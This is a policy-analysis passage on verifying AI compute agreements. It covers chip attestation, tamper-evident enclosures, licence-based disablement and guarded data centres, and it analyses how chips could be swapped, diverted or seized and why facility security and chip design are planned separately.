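Aarne proposes extending attestation to a whole data centre by combining the chips' reports with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne argues that designers of new data centres should plan for this verifiability from the start, so that the operator or a customer can prove claims about the site's equipment and activities to outsiders.

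Verifiability would have commercial uses before any treaty existed. An AI company could show a regulator at any moment that it meets its security requirements, or reassure a foreign customer. Later, the same records could support an international agreement, for example by proving that a model runs with particular safeguards or has a certain general design, without revealing its weights.

Aarne's short talk does not specify how to join the records. One simple method would be to give each entry a time, a rack slot and a hash of the entry before it. If the verifier regularly received the latest hash, it could detect changes to earlier entries, because rewriting an entry would change every later hash. The operator could still write an entry that was false from the start, so the verifier needs separate sources to compare.

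### A chip swapped during a repair

Suppose a technician at the imaginary 1,000-rack site repairs a tray with four accelerators. The technician secretly replaces one of them with an older accelerator that has a genuine identity of its own, and hides the newer one in a toolbox. The joint record might look like this:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Access log | A technician and an escort enter the hall |
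| 14:06 | Attestation | Four accelerators in rack 212, tray 7, stop reporting |
| 14:07–14:32 | Camera | The tray goes to a workbench and returns to the rack |
| 14:35 | Repair log | Coolant hose replaced, no accelerators changed |
| 14:40 | Attestation | Four accelerators report from tray 7, one with a new identity |
| 15:10 | Access log | The technician and the escort leave |

The attestation entry at 14:40 reveals the swap, because one identity doesn't match the signed inventory. A count would still find four accelerators. The camera may show only two people at a workbench, and the broken seal isn't evidence of a swap, because the repair required breaking it. Without the repair log, the new identity could belong to a legitimate replacement. The access log identifies the two people to question, and the hall's exit scanner should show whether they took an accelerator out. If the system compares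 the identities immediately, guards have half an hour to stop the two people.

How soon the system detects the swap depends on how often the accelerators report. With one report a day, it might not detect the swap until long after the technician had left. Hourly reports from all 72,000 accelerators would come to only 20 a second, which an ordinary server could handle.

Other swaps are harder to detect. If the technician installs a dead accelerator, one report is missing, which looks the same as a real fault until someone examines the tray. If the technician installs a device that forwards requests to the original accelerator in another building, all four identities are correct. The verifier then can't detect the swap from the attestation records and has to rely on the exit scanner, a search for unexplained signals, or an inspector who disconnects the tray and requests the identities again.

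Honest mistakes would also produce alarms. At the highest failure rate considered earlier, the site repairs 7,200 accelerators a year. If staff enter the wrong identity in 1% of those repairs, the records disagree 72 times a year without any cheating. Most of these errors should be easy to resolve by reading the installed chip's identity again and finding the discarded chip in the store.

### The missing standards

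Aarne says much of the technology exists in some form, but governments can't require it or write it into an agreement without precise standards. Ruiloba Portilla's report, written with Aarne as mentor, analyses existing security standards as groundwork for minimum verifiability requirements, which don't exist yet.

Rezabek and colleagues warn that cloud providers do not all record a server's start-up software in the same way, so a verifier may be unable to compare a TPM's report with the processor's. DCEA also needs an agreed definition of what the owner's certificate means. A certificate that a server is in "a trusted data centre" is of little use unless it specifies which guards, barriers and repair rules the site must have, who has checked them, and when it expires.

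The joint record would need a common format that links a chip's identity to its slot, seal, camera footage and repair history. It would also need rules on how closely the clocks must agree, how long a chip may go without reporting, and who can see the footage. Above all, the parties would have to agree on what counts as proof that a chip is in a particular slot.

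## Why facility security and chip design are planned separately

A standard for proving that a chip is in a particular slot would have to cover both the chip and the room around it, but most documents cover only one. Engineers who design sealed chips tend to leave out the building, and people who write rules for secure buildings tend to accept whatever chips the operator installs.

### How the documents divide the subject

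*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on an August 2024 workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It defines a hardware-enabled mechanism as one that relies on functions embedded in the hardware used to develop or run AI systems, including network cards and switches. This definition excludes fences, guards and cameras. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues consider protection against physical attack essential, possibly even against states, but list it as an open problem for hardware research. Ansari covers 20 mechanisms, including power meters for whole data centres, but these meters do not prevent unauthorised entry.

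The US directive on secure rooms (ICD 705) and the British NPSA's guidance for data centre owners both deal with the building. An operator could follow either one with any make of accelerator.

The SL5 draft sets rules for buildings and also requires tamper protection for the accelerator's computing cores and memory. Thiergart and colleagues still put the building rules in a separate section, because the US government's catalogue of security controls, which they use for the rest of the draft, has no direct equivalent for them. Their technical experts worked in five groups, on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel, with none specifically for buildings. Baker and colleagues' layers of verification also include both security features in the chip and equipment that needs physical protection.

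The papers rarely explain why they treat facility security and chip design separately. Ansari comes closest, but describes a different split, between policy researchers, who propose mechanisms without checking whether engineers can build them, and engineers who study secure hardware, who seldom consider governance. The five reasons below are mostly inferences from what the papers say about the strengths and needs of each layer.

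### Protection that travels with the chip

Facility security protects chips only while they are inside the facility. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that an accelerator that enforces rules itself would not run a prohibited job even after being smuggled out of the authorities' reach. Governments would also have less need to track who owned it. Similarly, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the United States might not need to extend its export controls to third countries if chips could reliably report their location and exporters could deactivate those that reached a prohibited country.

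This is a good reason to put protection in the chip, but it does not remove the need to secure the building. Aarne and Petrie write that states could do without a register of chips if the enclosures were perfectly tamper-proof, the chips blocked every violation, and there were no concern about chips without the mechanism. They think it very unlikely that all this will be true when states first rely on flexHEGs, so they want inspectors to visit registered chips at random. A thief who steals a chip can also spend months working on it in a laboratory, which would be much harder in a guarded hall.

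### Who controls the chip and the building

Chip makers decide what goes into an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne note that building a flexHEG into the chip would need a lot of help from the chip's manufacturer. Even a change to the firmware, the low-level code that runs the device, usually needs the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. The data centre's operator chooses the guards and locks, and the host state decides whether foreign inspectors may enter. Researchers who want to persuade a chip maker such as Nvidia therefore have little reason to write about facility security.

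This reason applies less to companies that control both the hardware and the building. Google designs its own TPUs and runs the buildings that house them, and its hardened racks already combine signals from the machines with alarms from the room. Amazon puts its own network cards into its Nvidia NVL72 systems, and Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for a retrofit. They warn that large cloud companies set up and encrypt their networks in their own ways, and that replacing these methods with a flexHEG version would probably be possible but costly. The separation therefore seems to result more from how the industry buys its chips than from the technology.

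### Skills and certificates

Facility security and chip design need different specialists. For a tamper-evident enclosure, Petrie and Aarne would recruit specialists in hardware engineering, hardware security and data centre operations. For the guarantee processor, they would recruit chip designers and people who can analyse finished chips. They estimate that designing the processor would take 10 to 40 person-years.

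Hardware and rooms are also certified separately. Laboratories test cryptographic modules under FIPS 140, and officials accredit rooms under ICD 705. A site could pass both without anyone checking how the layers work together. For example, the module might resist an attack lasting an hour, while the building's repair rules let a technician keep it on a workbench overnight.

Separate training and certificates explain why facility security and chip design are planned separately, but they don't justify it. Petrie and Aarne would begin their enclosure project by studying security and maintenance in AI data centres, and would write repair procedures that prevent technicians from disguising tampering as maintenance.

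### Deployment times

Petrie and Aarne estimate that redesigned chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to make the previous generation useless for frontier development. They allow one to four years for manufacturers to change all the leading designs, which is a rough guess because Nvidia does not publish its schedules. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to supersede the old ones, based on data from the research institute Epoch AI on Nvidia's installed computing power. If the growth in computing power slowed, older chips would stay useful for longer and the estimate would rise.

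| Measure | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned accelerators displace older ones | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Development and wide deployment of mechanisms on the chip | 5.5–8 years | An earlier estimate that Ansari cites |
| FlexHEG parts added to existing accelerators, if integration proves easy | 2–4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Tamper-evident enclosures for existing accelerators | 1–3 years | Petrie and Aarne |
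| Jointly monitored fences and gates | Under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Network taps and guards at an existing site | Weeks or months (a design goal) | Cankaya |
| New buildings and hardware for SL5 | Years of planning, with 2028 or 2029 as the target | Thiergart and colleagues |

If a manufacturer had started work in April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne published their estimate, the new chips would replace the old ones between the end of 2028 and early 2033. The early end of that range falls within the SL5 Task Force's target period for its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues focus on requirements that take years to prepare, including secure buildings and secure accelerators. They also warn that developers must approach chip makers before a new chip's basic design is settled, because they cannot influence it later.

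A new secure building is therefore not a quick alternative to a new chip. Operators can add cameras, seals and taps to existing sites more quickly, so it makes sense to start with those, but their speed is a poor reason to postpone work on chips. Ansari warns that hardware-level governance depends on a few firms making most of the advanced chips, and that this concentration may not last much longer than the research would take.

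### Different adversaries

Ordinary guards protect the chips' owner from outsiders, but a guarantee processor has to work even if the owner is the attacker. Petrie and Aarne describe separate threats for domestic regulation, treaty verification, treaty enforcement and the protection of model weights, and a defence that works for one may fail for another.

This justifies designing the two layers differently, but the same adversary can still face both. A spy who gets past the guards can then attack the chip, so the SL5 draft calls for tamper protection inside a guarded room. Under a treaty, the government that commands the guards may also control the accelerators.

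Planning each layer against its own adversary can also leave some attacks unaddressed. Security guards cannot hold off their own country's army, so building planners can do little against a government seizure. Cankaya assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, which excludes an open seizure. Chip designers who aim only for tamper evidence do not cover it either. Petrie and Aarne consider a government that openly breaks a treaty, but defending against it requires the hardest version of their design.

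### Three failures

The table compares the layers in three cases, assuming that the building has foreign inspectors and that the chip has a guarantee processor, a tamper response and a licence that must be renewed regularly.

| Failure | What the building does | What the chip does | What neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host state expels the inspectors and seizes the site | Alerts other states when the cameras and taps go silent | Stops working when its licence expires, and disables itself if someone opens it | Return the chips, or stop the state from using them for permitted work until the licences expire |
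| Someone diverts a few chips | May catch them at the gate, or reveal a gap at the next inventory | Can show its approximate location, and stops when its licence expires | Prove whether a missing chip was lost, stolen or hidden by the state |
| A state never declares a cluster | Nothing, because no inspector is there | Refuses forbidden work, but only if it has a guarantee processor | Find the site, or control chips without the mechanism |

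### Seizure of the site

If the government hosting the imaginary site of 72,000 accelerators expelled the inspectors, other states would know almost at once. An agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so they would not need to prove what the accelerators were computing. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors already presume a serious violation when a state refuses to cooperate. But the building would be of no use to the other states once the inspectors had left.

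Built-in disablement, such as a licence that must be renewed, can limit what the government gains. The guarantee processor has a secure clock and blocks the accelerator if it runs too long without a signed renewal. The renewal can arrive by any route, so the accelerator doesn't need an internet connection.

This helps more when licences are short. With three-month licences, a government that seized the site just after a renewal would have about 156 million chip-hours (72,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days). That is more than seven times what Meta's cluster of 16,384 GPUs could provide during the 54 days of Llama 3 training described earlier. The guarantee processors might still block a forbidden training run, but only if they could detect it. With one-week licences, the government would have about 12 million chip-hours. Frequent renewals are a burden for operators, so Petrie and Aarne suggest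 delivering licences over one-way data links, which let licences in but no data out.

The government's other option is to open the accelerators and remove the guarantee hardware. With 5,000 experts each opening one accelerator a week, the whole site would take about 14 weeks. If the tamper response destroyed half of the accelerators, 36,000 would remain, still more than twice as many as in Meta's cluster. The tamper response therefore has to disable nearly every accelerator, or make each one very slow to open. A flaw in the guarantee processor's software would be worse, because the government could exploit it on all the accelerators at once.

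Ansari describes another design, by Petrie, that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls some essential circuits and needs a valid licence to keep them working. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one processor, but no single casing would protect the blocks. An assessment that Ansari cites found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

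### The danger of sabotage

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a mechanism that can disable a country's accelerators could also be used as a weapon against that country. A state that helped design the hardware could hide a way to shut it down with a signal or a timer. It could also introduce small, unpredictable errors that slow the other country's research. They compare this kind of sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

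Petrie and colleagues reply by pointing to the separate tamper circuits described earlier, which are meant to be impossible to trigger remotely. They also make permanent disablement optional, so a country that feared sabotage could accept a version that erases the keys and leaves the chip working. Separating the circuits is a sensible defence against hackers, but it doesn't rule out a hidden trigger installed at the factory. It also doesn't stop a saboteur in the server hall from drilling into the casings, so the data centre still needs guards to prevent that.

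Licences create another danger, because whoever issues them could withhold them. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that disabling a country's chips would require all of them to agree. However, this makes licences less effective against a seizure, because a government that seizes the site can license the accelerators itself if it is one of the issuers. Requiring every issuing state to sign would prevent this, but it would also let each state shut down its rivals. Aarne and Petrie discuss this mutual veto as a possible way to preserve the balance of power, though countries that rely on AI for hospitals or defence might find it hard to accept. They also suggest that small clusters, or models already approved as safe, could always remain usable.

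Even without sabotage, enforcing rules through the chips could make an agreement less stable. Aarne and Petrie modelled a race between two blocs that value winning about 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power. If breaking the agreement first gives a bloc at most a 75% chance of winning, a 10% risk of catastrophe in the race could be enough to keep both in the agreement. They tentatively favour relying on verification alone, because it would give the first bloc to break the agreement a smaller advantage. With verification alone, the other bloc can respond as soon as it detects the breach. If the rules are locked into the chips, a bloc that has secretly learned to remove the lock gains a lead while its rival is still trying to unlock its own chips.

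### A few diverted chips

Guards and inventories are most useful before a chip leaves the data centre. After that, only the chip's own protections remain. The chip might be designed to run only near a trusted landmark server, or its supervisors could stop renewing its licence. But an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and disabling that device later would not recover the model.

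Small losses can also add up. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government diverts chips to a secret site and reports them as lost. The excuse is plausible only if some chips do go missing. If a country has a million accelerators and 0.3% disappear without explanation each year, that is 3,000 chips, more than the 2,048 DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

The layers work well together here. Better inventories reduce accidental losses, which makes it less believable that missing chips were lost by accident, and refusing licences to missing chips reduces the benefit of hiding them. Refusing licences would also help a government that really has lost chips regain its rivals' confidence.

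### A cluster that nobody declares

A secret cluster has no inspectors, cameras or taps. Its builders could use chips made secretly without a guarantee processor, or stockpiled older chips that never had one. Sealed chips would help only if the builders had no other source of chips.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore begin with the supply of chips. States would register the factories and some of the equipment inside them, and inspectors would check production lines at random. A census would cover chips already sold. They expect most of these chips to be fairly easy to count, because a few companies own them and export controls already require those companies to keep records. However, a government could order its companies to falsify those records.

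Finding the remaining chips would be a job for intelligence agencies. They could look for unexplained buildings in satellite images, monitor factories that could be converted, investigate possible front companies, and watch for sudden changes in leading researchers' behaviour. Ansari adds that infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. Aarne and Petrie admit that proving no secret government site exists would be very hard, but they think states could probably reduce the unaccounted computing power to a level comparable with other marginal sources, such as gaming chips.

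Guarding declared data centres helps indirectly against secret clusters, because good records at those sites make it harder to take accelerators to supply them.

### The dispute over trusted chips

The flexHEG papers propose hardware in or beside the accelerator that every party can audit and trust. Cankaya thinks rival states will not trust a common chip, and instead relies on guarded sites and several independent checks.

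Aarne and Petrie's best argument is that the trusted part can be small and public. The guarantee processor does not need to be as fast as the accelerator, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security chips. Experts from rival states could review such a design together and demand a reason for each choice. Inspectors would watch the factories, and a laboratory would examine one finished device in 1,000. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 63%. For 5,000 devices it would be over 99%, but for the 72 in a single NVL72 system it would be only 7%. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing a large secret training run than at preventing the theft of one model, and it works only if the laboratory can recognise the tampering.

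Cankaya doubts that it can. Nobody has solved the problem of proving that an advanced chip contains no sabotage from the supply chain, and in Cankaya's view rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone their own. According to Baker and colleagues, checking whether a scan of a finished chip matches its published design is also an open research problem. States have some historical reason for suspicion. Aarne and Petrie themselves mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and they think similar weaknesses might be even harder to spot in physical defences. The failure, described earlier, to agree on anything but very simple electronics for checking nuclear warheads also supports Cankaya's view.

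Speed is another argument for Cankaya's approach, which uses parts already on the market and doesn't require the guards to examine the silicon. But "weeks or months" is Cankaya's requirement for the system, and nobody has yet shown that a complete installation can meet it.

Proposals for facility security and chip design overlap. Baker and colleagues class flexHEGs with network taps because both can check the data that passes between accelerators. Aarne and Petrie also propose a version of flexHEGs for states that cannot agree on one processor. Each of two blocs would supply its own processor, all data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Cankaya's scheme likewise has each side compute its own results and compare them with the other's.

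Aarne and Petrie's paired processors still need an enclosure that both blocs trust, to protect the mechanism that compares the outputs. Cankaya avoids the need for one by keeping the equipment under guard, but this works only as long as the guards stay. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, or having each bloc design the enclosure for its rival's chips, since it would have every reason to make that enclosure strong. They would not have a bloc design the guarantee processor for its rival's chips, because it could hide a flaw that let it restrict those chips.

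The case for Cankaya's approach is stronger against hidden cheating in the next few years, because it does not have to wait for a new chip or for agreement on the chip's design. It offers almost no protection once a government seizes the site. A flexHEG with disablement could still help after a seizure, but it requires the least proven parts of the technology.

### Designing both layers together

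A joint design could make each layer easier to build. Petrie and Aarne say little is known about how often AI accelerators need maintenance and how much designers could reduce that need. Maintenance needs affect both the casing and the repair rules. In Meta's training of Llama 3, hardware caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, and faults in the GPUs or their memory caused 58.7%. If the casing enclosed only the GPUs and their memory, technicians could deal with about a quarter of the hardware faults without opening it. A designer who considered only the chip might also enclose the pumps and power supplies, so inspectors would have to replace more seals after repairs.

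Device logs and site records could also be checked against each other. Aarne and Petrie suggest having each device record when it loses power, so that its owner has to explain every gap. At a guarded site, inspectors could compare these gaps with the camera footage and the repair log. If an accelerator was off for three hours but the repair took 20 minutes, they would have reason to investigate.

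The casing could also be simpler in a guarded hall, where it only has to delay an attacker until the guards arrive, or show damage that the next inspector will notice. In an unguarded warehouse, it might have to withstand months of expert work. States could therefore begin with cameras and simple seals, and add stronger hardware as they replace their accelerators. But the simpler casing would not be enough after a seizure, so states that fear one would still need the stronger version.

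Joint design adds development and hardware costs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside project to develop a working flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million, before any mass production. Aarne and Petrie give examples in which the extra hardware cost is 5%, or 10% with duplicate components. For the imaginary site's $4 billion worth of racks, that would be $200 million or $400 million. Both percentages are far higher than the 0.1% to 0.5% that MIRI estimates for the parts of its shielded pod.

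If the building has to wait for the final casing design, a delay at the chip maker delays the whole site. A hall built around one type of casing may not suit the next generation of accelerators. Chip designers, builders and inspectors would also need to see one another's plans, so more people would know the weak points. Aarne and Petrie argue for publishing the oversight procedures anyway, because the states most likely to attack the system would already know those procedures from taking part in it.

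The teams could agree early on the size of the sealed unit, how an inspector reads a chip's identity, what the chip records during a repair, and what happens when its licence expires. Each team could then work separately at its own speed, and operators could guard existing sites without waiting for the new chips.
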